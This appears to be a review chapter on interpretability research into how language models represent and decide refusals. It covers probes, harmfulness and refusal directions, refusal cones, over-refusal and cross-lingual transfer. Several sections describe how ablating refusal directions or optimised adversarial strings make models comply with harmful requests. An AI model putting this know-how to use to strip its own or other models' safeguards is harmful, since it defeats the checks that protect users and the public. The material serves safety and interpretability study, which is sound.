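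If three points on a page don't lie on one line, a straight line can split them into any two groups. This fails with four points. If they form a square, for example, no straight line separates two opposite corners from the other two. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can split up to 4,097 points in any way, as long as they have no special alignment. A probe's accuracy on its own 48 training prompts is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

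### Testing the probe on a new topic

The real test of a probe is its accuracy on prompts it was not trained on. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* trained probes on part of the prompt set and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was between 73 and 100 per cent with the true labels, depending on the model, and about 50 per cent, or chance, with shuffled labels.

A stricter version holds out a whole topic. The sensitive prompts cover Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, COVID, and Xi Jinping and the Party. The researcher trains the probe on five topics with their controls, tests it on the sixth, and repeats until each topic has been held out once. A probe that had learned only features specific to Tiananmen would fail on Tibet.

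| Model | Average accuracy on the unseen topic, best layer (%) | Weakest topic |
|---|---:|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | None |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | None |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 100 | None |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0 | Tiananmen (94%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0 | Tiananmen (94%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.9 | Xinjiang (88%) |
| GLM-4 9B | 94.8 | Tiananmen (81%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 93.8 | Xinjiang (75%) |

These scores are good evidence that the activations contain something common to all six topics. They are much weaker evidence of differences between models, because the percentages imply at most four mistakes out of 48 for any model. The paper suggests that training GLM-Z1 to reason sharpened its representation compared with GLM-4, but the two models' scores differ by only about four prompts.

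The choice of layer also inflates some models' scores, because the paper uses the best layer, chosen after the results were known. Averaging over a range of middle-to-late layers fixed in advance changes the score by less than 6 points for six of the eight models, but lowers GLM-4's score to 78.8 per cent and Phi-4-mini's to 83.3 per cent.

A larger problem is that all six topics concern China or its ruling party, and the controls do not. A probe that detected only whether a prompt is about China could pass the test without measuring political sensitivity. Adding harmless prompts about Chinese cooking or geography to the controls would help to separate political sensitivity from the subject of China.

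### What the words alone give away

Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues had used to study refusal. A simple classifier given only which words each prompt contained, with no access to a language model, scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Prompt length alone scored 0.799. A probe could therefore do well on these prompts just by detecting vocabulary.

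The wording of the prompts also affects the direction a researcher finds. Noël built directions for a different concept, whether a prompt looks like a test of the model, by placing identical tasks inside 36 combinations of framing text. Two directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different framings averaged 0.37. An auditor who builds a direction from one style of prompt may be measuring that style as much as the concept.

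One remedy is to compare the probe with something that can access the prompt but not the model's decision. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) made this comparison for a form of deflection. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests that mildly conflicted with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It gave substantive answers to 58 and responded to the other 42 with clarifying questions. A probe trained on the activations just before the reply predicted which kind of reply the model would give with 87 per cent accuracy on unseen prompts, after adjusting for the unequal group sizes. In most layers, the probe beat all 200 probes trained on shuffled labels.

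Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, which had not written any of the replies. This probe predicted the large model's behaviour with 72 per cent accuracy, so much of the first probe's success came from the prompts themselves. Some of the 14-point gap between the probes may reflect the larger model's richer representation of the same text. Ablating the direction gave stronger evidence. It reduced clarifying questions from 21 of 50 prompts to 9, while ablating a random direction reduced them only to 19.

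*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applies a similar standard to a different decision, whether a small model declines or invents an answer when it can't answer a factual question. For Qwen3 1.7B, always predicting an invented answer would be right 73 per cent of the time, so raw accuracy is misleading here too. Kazei compared a probe for this decision with four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, its length and any year it mentioned. The probe beat the best of them by 7.4 points for Qwen3 and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a margin within the noise.

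### Recognition without refusal

A model may recognise something without acting on it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* gives Yi-1.5 9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, as an example. Probes separated political prompts from controls in Yi with high accuracy, yet Yi refused none of the political prompts in English and only one in 16 (6.2 per cent) in Chinese. The paper concludes that post-training never taught Yi to refuse what it recognises.

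That may be right, but the evidence for Yi is weaker than for the other models. The paper left Yi out of its main results because of data quality problems, and reports no held-out-topic score for it. High accuracy on the training prompts would not make up for this, since a probe trained on shuffled labels can match it. Yi also has no slant score, so its few refusals don't rule out slanted answers.

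GLM-4 is a better-supported example. Its probe reached 94.8 per cent on unseen topics, but the model refused nothing in English and most of its Chinese answers were accurate. Qwen2.5 had a similar probe score, 99 per cent, yet human readers labelled nearly all its Chinese answers as propaganda. An auditor could not tell from the probe scores alone which model's Chinese answers were mostly accurate.

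The results also suggest an answer to the puzzle about GLM-Z1. Its probe made no mistakes on unseen topics, so the model probably represents English questions about Tiananmen as sensitive, or at least as questions about China, but answers them anyway.

There is similar evidence for harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, separated harmful from harmless requests with a single direction in each of 12 models. These included base models, which have no post-training, and models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. This fits the idea that recognition doesn't depend on refusal. But harmful requests also tend to contain distinctive words, which base models represent too, so the direction may track vocabulary rather than intent.

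### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

To separate recognition from refusal, researchers need cases where a model does one without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They compared activations in Llama and Qwen chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn lie between these two positions.

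At each position, Zhao and colleagues found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which centre was closer to accepted harmful requests and which to refused harmless ones. At the end of the user's request, harmful requests tended to group with other harmful requests even when the model went on to accept them. By the end of the prompt, accepted harmful requests tended to group with accepted harmless ones, and refused harmless requests with refused harmful ones. The earlier position therefore mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the later one mainly reflected whether the model would refuse it.

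*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another explanation, which grouping alone can't rule out. The model might misclassify the unusual requests by the end of the prompt, in which case the later activations would still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly.

To test it, the researchers reversed the usual connection between harm and refusal. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmful request the correct reply now sounds like agreement, and for a harmless one it sounds like a refusal. Zhao and colleagues added either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations and recorded the reply:

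| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| How to make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the reply as expected if it changed the model's assessment of the request. The refusal direction produced "No" in both cases, including for the bomb, where "No" is the wrong assessment. This suggests that it mainly makes refusal-like words more likely. The "No" about the cake is therefore poor evidence that the model's assessment stayed the same, since the refusal direction would probably have produced that word anyway. The test is stronger evidence that the two directions differ than that the refusal direction leaves the assessment unchanged.

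Later attempts to repeat the test had mixed results, so the causal evidence is uneven across model families. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that adding a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies from Qwen2.5 14B. It also reversed 23 per cent of replies from Llama 3.1 8B, but none in a follow-up that matched the size of the intervention and included random directions as a control.

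Other results from Zhao and colleagues support the distinction without relying on this test. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal harmfulness signal. In Qwen2, that signal also correctly classified 75 per cent of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful content.

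The harmfulness directions also varied more between kinds of risk, such as violence and fraud, than the refusal directions did. If that holds generally, a model could recognise many kinds of content separately and still refuse them in much the same way. Joad and colleagues found larger differences among refusal directions, but they included many more reasons to refuse, such as missing information in a question.

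### What the refusal decision draws on

A model that recognises a request as harmful may also encode much about why it is wrong, and its refusals may or may not depend on that information. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this mainly in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The study built "moral directions" from datasets of everyday moral judgements, short stories and fables, then compared how strongly those directions affected the model's moral judgements and its refusals.

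The comparison used an interchange test, which copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. The prompts come in matched pairs. In one illustrative pair, the first prompt asks for help embezzling from an employer and the second asks for help handling the employer's money honestly. The researcher runs both, copies activity from one run into the other, and measures how far the refusal score moves. The next step is to copy only the part that lies along *k* chosen directions and calculate

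*R*(*k*) = (change in score from copying *k* directions) / (change in score from copying everything).

If copying everything raised the refusal score by 10 and copying only the moral directions raised it by 2.4, *R* would be 0.24. The researcher calculates the same fraction for a score that tracks whether the model is about to approve or disapprove of an action. Over 42 pairs, the results were:

| Moral directions copied | *R* for moral judgement | *R* for refusal |
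|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about as much as copying the whole moral set. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and make little use of the model's wider moral representation.

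The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal lay outside the moral directions, but about two-thirds also lay outside the harm direction, so something else must contribute. The sample was also small, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so the difference could be zero. The test also measured an internal score instead of actual refusals, which are rare in OLMo-3. The model refused only about 17 per cent of the most harmful requests in a graded set.

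The result was different in Llama 3.1 8B, where copying moral directions had nearly the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgement (0.79), and copying the harm direction alone gave 0.59. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on broader moral content, though the comparison depends partly on which layer the researcher chose. For Qwen2.5 7B, 19 pairs were too few to decide between the two patterns. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B looked more like OLMo-3, but the only evidence is the similarity between its refusal and harm directions, not an interchange test.

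Reblitz-Richardson treats OLMo-3 as the only model with a causal result and the other three as consistency checks. If the contrast holds up, a probe for moral wrongness could predict refusals reasonably well in a model like Llama and poorly in a model like OLMo-3, even if it measured the concept accurately in both.

### Decisions made during written reasoning

The probes described so far are applied at the end of the prompt to detect a decision. That makes sense for a model that starts its answer immediately, because the first few words often determine whether it will refuse. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and the decision could form anywhere along it.

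Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested how much the written reasoning matters in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open reasoning models, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers for each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. They then compared how much the scores varied across all 25 answers with how much they varied among answers that followed the same reasoning.

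Suppose one chain of reasoning always leads to refusal and another always leads to compliance. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 when the two sets of answers are pooled but zero within each chain, so the reasoning accounts for all the variation. Every model showed a reduction of this kind on many prompts, so the decision is often not yet fixed when the reasoning begins. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003 once the reasoning was fixed, which means the reasoning almost completely determined the final answer. But its scores often varied little to begin with, because it refused most prompts whatever reasoning it wrote.

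Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 prompts on which the reasoning changed whether the model complied, and restarted generation ten times after each sentence of that reasoning. In a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was usually settled early, often by the first sentence. Two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results, with average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 in one case. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

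A model trained to imitate a teacher's reasoning may produce text that looks like deliberation after the outcome is fixed. But the Llama and GPT-OSS models also differ in size and safety training, so the experiment can't show that distillation caused the difference. The 32 prompts came from the cases where reasoning mattered most, and on many other prompts the models gave the same kind of answer every time.

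Reblitz-Richardson found further evidence that reasoning can still change GPT-OSS-20B's decision. Inserting reasoning that described seven harmless requests as harmful made the model refuse all seven. Inserting reasoning that excused harmful requests made it comply with six of ten that it had previously refused, and with five of the ten in a repeat.

A probe on the prompt cannot always predict whether a model that reasons before answering will refuse. If the model refuses a request after half of its possible chains of thought, the activation at the end of the prompt is the same each time, so even a perfect probe would be right about only half the answers. The probe could still estimate the probability of refusal, but to predict a particular answer, a researcher would also have to probe the activations during the reasoning.

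### Two boundaries

A probe trained to separate sensitive from neutral prompts shows which prompts the model recognises as sensitive, and these may differ from the prompts it refuses. For Yi, the probe would classify all 16 Chinese political prompts as sensitive, although the model refused only one. For a model that refuses harmless requests while representing them as harmless, the probe would classify refused requests as neutral.

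Training the probe on the model's responses instead of the prompts' subjects brings the two maps closer together, as in Jalal-Kamali's experiment, but the auditor must first collect those responses. A probe for recognition is more useful for choosing what to test. Prompts that score as sensitive but get ordinary answers are worth checking for slant or omission. Refused prompts with low scores may point to a restriction the probe was not built to find.

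## Intervention experiments on safety refusals: one direction or many

Probes show what a model's activations contain, but to find out what its refusals depend on, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. Most of these experiments use plainly harmful requests, because models refuse them often and openly. The first results suggested that one direction in activation space controls refusal in general. Later work found several directions that can control it, and some refusals that the original direction barely affects.

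### How to find and test a direction

Let *a*(*x*) be the activation that a prompt *x* produces at some chosen point in the model. The usual way to find a refusal direction is the difference in means,

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *a*(*x*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ *a*(*y*ⱼ),

where the *x*ᵢ are *n* harmful prompts and the *y*ⱼ are *m* harmless ones. Dividing *r* by its length gives a direction *r̂* of length 1, and the projection score of a prompt is

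*s*(*x*) = *r̂* · *a*(*x*),

which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. In the earlier graph-paper example, *r* was (4, 3), so *r̂* is (0.8, 0.6), and a refused prompt at (5, 5) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

This formula compares two sets of prompts without using the model's responses, so the difference it finds may reflect refusal, harmfulness, vocabulary or anything else that separates the two sets.

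Adding *r* to the activations tests whether a high score is sufficient to cause a refusal. Removing the direction fixes every score at zero and tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal.

Both tests can mislead. A large push can take activations far outside their normal range, where the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how it ordinarily works. A removal that damages the model so much that it writes gibberish will also stop it from refusing. Researchers therefore check that the responses remain coherent and that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

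### The evidence for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They kept the candidate that performed best on separate validation prompts, then tested it on 100 new prompts of each kind. Removing the direction made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

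They measured the effect of removal by searching responses for stock refusal phrases and by using a safety classifier to judge whether the responses contained harmful content. The classifier guards against counting gibberish as a success.

The models also kept most of their other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before removal and 79.8 per cent after. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and on which scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model from each family. TruthfulQA includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse, so the direction may affect more than refusal.

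Another experiment changed the prompt instead of the activations. An optimised string of characters that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing also lowered its scores along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts. Random strings of the same length did not. This suggests the model uses the direction in its ordinary processing, although the experiment covered only one model and one string.

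Arditi and colleagues chose the best of many candidate directions, so they describe their result as an existence proof. They also acknowledge that the direction could represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

With the refusal direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 62.9 per cent of requests without its default system prompt, but only 4.4 per cent with it. Something else was evidently still holding back harmful content when the prompt was present, so there is a limit to how necessary the direction is.

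### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for example because a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. The 11 directions that Joad and colleagues computed cover several such reasons. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13 with a general safety direction. These differences are unlikely to be noise, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt had average similarities of at least 0.95.

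To compare the directions, the researchers steered three models on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of both kinds of prompt with every direction. This result alone is weak evidence of a shared control, because any direction strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything would produce it.

Weaker steering provides a better comparison. Steps of the same size had different effects, so the directions are not equally strong. But at settings where they caused similar amounts of over-refusal in Gemma, they also produced similar rates of correct refusal:

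| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 98 | 65 |
| Crime | 98 | 66 |
| Harmless prompts that look risky | 95 | 65 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100 | 66 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 95 | 69 |

None of these directions let the model refuse harmful prompts without also refusing many harmless ones. The exact rates are less reliable than the comparison between directions. Each model was meant to refuse half of the prompts in each group before steering, but one set of results gives Llama starting refusal rates of 44 and 26 per cent.

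The directions did affect how Gemma refused. When the researchers steered it along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it cited its own limitations in all its refusals. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and could not steal. Steering along several safety directions instead made it cite harm or ethics in every refusal. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the first direction most often produced safety refusals.

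Removing directions gave less uniform results. After the researchers removed a safety direction, Gemma still refused 34 to 45 per cent of the prompts in each of the four non-safety categories, but at most 15 per cent of those in any safety category. When they removed each of the 11 directions in turn and tested Gemma on a common set of prompts, ten of the removals each eliminated less than 5 per cent of its refusals.

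The outcome also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Of two directions built from the same safety dataset, one eliminated 76 per cent of Gemma's refusals and the other 2 per cent. According to the paper's summary, a direction built from all 11 kinds of prompt eliminated 70 to 87 per cent of refusals, depending on the model. According to its detailed results, however, such mixtures averaged only 27 to 46 per cent, and the higher figures came from other selections of prompts. The evidence for a shared control is therefore stronger for causing refusals than for removing them.

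### Two directions with one control

The graph-paper example showed that different directions can trigger the same refusal. A version with three numbers also shows why removing those directions can have different effects. Suppose each activation contains three numbers. The model refuses when the first number is above 3, and the other two affect only the wording of the refusal. Harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0), requests for hate speech average (8, 8, 0), and requests that treat the model as a person average (8, 0, 8). Subtracting the harmless average gives two refusal directions, (8, 8, 0) and (8, 0, 8). Their cosine similarity is

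(8 × 8 + 8 × 0 + 0 × 8) / (√128 × √128) = 64 / 128 = 0.5.

| Starting activation | Intervention | New activation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (0, 0, 0) | Add half the hate-speech direction | (4, 4, 0) | Refuses |
| Harmless (0, 0, 0) | Add half the person direction | (4, 0, 4) | Refuses |
| Hate speech (8, 8, 0) | Remove the hate-speech direction | (0, 0, 0) | Answers |
| Hate speech (8, 8, 0) | Remove the person direction | (4, 8, −4) | Refuses |

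Adding either direction raises the first number from 0 to 4, which causes a refusal. The wording of the refusal depends on the other two numbers, and it differs between the two directions. An experimenter who only counted refusals would see no difference between them.

Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding one. Removing the person direction only halves the first number for a hate-speech request, which leaves it above the threshold. More generally, the readout is the direction that decides the outcome. If an activation lies along the readout, removing a direction whose cosine with the readout is *c* leaves a fraction 1 − *c*² of the score, or 91 per cent when *c* is 0.3. Adding a long enough step along that same direction could still push a harmless prompt past the threshold. This may be why nearly every direction could make Gemma refuse, while removing most of them did little.

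Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for this kind of structure in real models. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many rarely active features called latents. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on correctly refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. They then averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked latents and steered the model along that average. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, as before. Steering with randomly chosen latents had much weaker and less regular effects.

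Different kinds of refusal also shared most of their top latents. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of Gemma's 16,384 latents were among the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. Other latents were specific to a few kinds, such as refusals to transcribe audio or predict share prices. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of latents, and a tail of more specific ones accounts for differences in style and subject. In the three-number example, the first number corresponds to the core and the other two to the tail.

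The steering results support this account better than the overlap does. Few latents are active at once, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Those weak entries could make the lists overlap even if the important latents differed. The meaning of a shared latent is also uncertain. A language model used to label the latents described one as being about harmful public messages on the combined data, but about unsupported formats on requests beyond the model's abilities.

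### Cones of directions

The three-number example has one readout, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* argues that real models have several mechanisms for refusal. The study searched for directions with an optimiser instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should let the model answer harmful requests while barely changing its responses to harmless ones.

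The study then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take *N* directions *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ of length 1 (with *n* = *N*), all at right angles to one another. The cone they define contains every combination

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. On graph paper, if *b*₁ points right and *b*₂ points up, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the page. Negative values are excluded because moving backwards along a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

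The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The optimiser was designed to find cones in which every direction controls refusal, but it achieved this only approximately. When the researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone, the share whose removal worked poorly at suppressing refusals grew with the number of dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations can hold more separate directions. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

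A single readout could explain a cone of directions that cause refusal, since adding any direction less than 90 degrees from the readout raises the score. The removal results are more informative. The squared cosines between five perpendicular directions and any one readout add up to at most 1, so at least one direction has a squared cosine of 0.2 or less. Removing that direction from an activation along the readout would leave at least 80 per cent of the score, which should rarely stop a firm refusal. If removing each of the five directions on its own usually stops refusal, a single readout is therefore a poor explanation, unless most refusals are close to the threshold.

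### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Directions at right angles may not be independent mechanisms, because removing one can weaken the other in a later layer. Suppose an activation scores 3 along one direction and 2 along the other. Removing the first direction changes the scores from (3, 2) to (0, 2), leaving the second unchanged. But if the next layer adds half of the first score to the second, the second score stays at 2 after the removal, whereas it would otherwise have risen to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

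*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* tested two orthogonal refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B, one of them computed by difference in means. On 128 harmful prompts, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, so the two could be parts of one mechanism.

The study proposes a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer examined. The researchers found several directions that approximately met this criterion and affected refusal more than random directions did, although each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last.

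The researchers then removed several of these directions from Gemma 2 2B at once. The effect grew with each added direction, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This contrast is the study's best evidence for separate mechanisms, because removing the same mechanism repeatedly should add little.

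However, an optimiser can find directions that change behaviour even if the model rarely uses them. To address this, the researchers trained strings of characters to suppress one of the independent directions, and the model then gave harmful answers to 36 per cent of requests. This shows that text can affect the direction, but it does not show that ordinary requests do. The researchers also trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which they had produced by intervening on the original refusal direction, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

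### How many dimensions a refusal needs

If one direction isn't enough to control a behaviour, researchers can add or remove several at once. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably control it. Let *S*(*k*) be the share of responses that change as intended and remain coherent when the intervention uses *k* directions. The behaviour has steering dimensionality *t* if, for both addition and removal, *S*(*k*) does not fall as *k* rises to *t* and barely improves beyond *t*.

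For safety refusals, the researchers compared 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For what they call general refusals, they paired harmless questions with written answers that either refused or helped. They used three methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions, and tested these sets on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models, and extra directions added little. In Qwen, all three extraction methods worked, so more than one direction could provide this control. For general refusals, however, the effect of adding directions in Llama largely levelled off at three for one method, but removing even five did not stop refusals. In Qwen, removal changed some responses but also made many incoherent.

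Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusals have a richer structure than safety refusals. But their two experiments also took activations from different points. The safety directions came from the end of a prompt, before the model answered, while the general directions came from after a complete answer. The general directions might therefore represent text that already contains a refusal, rather than the decision to refuse. These sets of five directions failed in the experiment, but a different method might find a smaller set that works.

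Another result avoids this problem. The researchers removed the safety directions, which did control safety refusals, while the model was following an instruction to refuse every request. The model mostly kept refusing. Refusals that come from a prompt instruction therefore seem to depend on something else, perhaps the model's general ability to follow instructions. That could also help explain why Llama-2 kept withholding harmful content under its default system prompt.

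An auditor can therefore see two identical refusals that have different causes. An intervention that removes a model's trained refusals may not remove those caused by an operator's instructions.

### Mistaken refusals

Over-refusal also tests the single-score account. If a model refuses a harmless request only because its score is slightly too high, the same direction should control both correct and mistaken refusals.

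Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared refusals of harmless and harmful requests, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as classifying the sentiment of a question about killing someone. To compute an over-refusal direction, they took the average activation on harmless requests the model refused and subtracted the average on those it answered. The cosine similarity between this direction and the harmful-refusal direction was 0.41. Joad and colleagues found an average of about 0.1 for a similar comparison in Gemma. The models' representations of the two kinds of refusal therefore overlap only partly.

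Over-refused prompts were also closer to answered prompts for the same task than to harmful requests. A refused translation request, for example, lay near other translation requests. Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal depends on the task, and that no single direction can correct it cleanly. They compared removal of the general direction with an intervention designed for each task:

| Refusals | Before (%) | General direction removed (%) | Task-specific intervention (%) |
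|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless requests | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Harmful requests | 65 | 20 | 30 |

Removing the general direction cut mistaken refusals by 30 points and correct ones by 45. The task-specific intervention eliminated the mistaken refusals but also removed more than half of the correct ones.

The evidence that over-refusal varies by task is suggestive but limited. The main dataset contains only 48 over-refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis, and the researchers report single runs. With so few examples, chance could explain much of the difference between the two reductions under general removal.

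Maskey and colleagues also report that it takes more dimensions to account for 80 per cent of the variation in activations for over-refusals than for correct refusals. But activations also vary with the task and the text, so this figure doesn't measure refusal alone. A study with many refused and answered examples of each task would be a better test. If the result holds, an auditor who finds that a model translates a sensitive passage can't assume it will also summarise or classify it.

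### The same direction in other languages

A direction computed from English prompts might reflect English wording. To test this, Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025). Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests across the languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect, raising compliance to around 90 per cent or more in the languages where the model normally refused.

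Wang and colleagues attribute this to the refusal directions being approximately parallel across languages. Refusal rates, however, varied more between languages than the directions did. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of harmful requests in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. They call Yoruba safety-misaligned because the models so often failed to refuse in it.

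Yoruba was also the study's only clearly low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or few language tools. Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Qwen2.5 14B. Without intervention, the model complied with 24.7 per cent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik.

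When compliance starts at 92 per cent, even a perfect intervention can raise it by only 8 points. Ivanova therefore measures the share of the possible increase that each direction achieves:

Δ = (*c*_after − *c*_before) / (1 − *c*_before),

where *c* is the compliance rate as a fraction. A value of 1 means that the model complies with everything after the intervention, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that it complies less.

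Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24 to 99 per cent, a Δ of about 0.99. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English, which rose from 5 to 6 per cent, and it reduced compliance in Bashkir itself, for a Δ of −1.30. Δ is the change divided by the largest possible increase, so this value is large because compliance fell by about 16 points and could have risen by only 12.

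Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably control refusal in any language. The Tajik results are less clear-cut, because the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik but raised compliance from 5 to 33 per cent in English and from 25 to 72 per cent in Belarusian. The Belarusian increase gives a Δ of about 0.63, so the Tajik direction must contain some of what controls refusal in other languages.

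The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that refusal directions transfer well between languages in which the model usually refuses harmful requests. In languages where it rarely refuses, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts contains little information about refusal, which limits what the method can detect.

The model may still be able to refuse in those languages. Adding the English direction lowered compliance with harmful requests from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik. This suggests that the languages share at least part of the mechanism that controls refusal, and that harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik often fail to activate it. Ivanova tested only one model, and translation errors may also have weakened the effect. Even with a shared direction, the refusal boundary can differ between languages, since the model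 can refuse a request in English but answer its Tajik translation.

### From one direction to one rule

It is tempting to infer that if one direction controls refusal, one rule decides what the model refuses. Suppose that the model refuses whenever

*r̂* · *a*(*x*) > *m*,

for some threshold *m*. This looks like a simple rule, and for activations it is. But *a*(*x*) is the result of many layers of computation on the prompt, and any number of separately learned associations can affect it. A simple boundary between activations can therefore correspond to a very irregular boundary between prompts.

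A model could have 100 unrelated restrictions, each on a different person's name. Any one of the names would raise the refusal score by 5, enough to cross the threshold. Removing the refusal direction would disable all 100 restrictions, and adding it would make the model refuse requests on any subject. A model with one general rule against harmful requests would respond to both interventions in the same way.

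Finding many directions that affect refusal doesn't show that a model has many rules either. In the three-number example, two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 affected the same threshold. The directions in a cone could also belong to successive stages of one computation, which is why *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* tested for independence. Even independent directions might respond to the same feature of a prompt.

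To count rules, researchers would have to intervene earlier, on whatever raises the score. In the imaginary model, they could block its response to one name and check whether it still refused the others. If it did, the restrictions would be separate even though they shared an output. Reblitz-Richardson's interchange tests come closer to this than removing the refusal direction does, because they measure how much particular information about a request contributes to the score.

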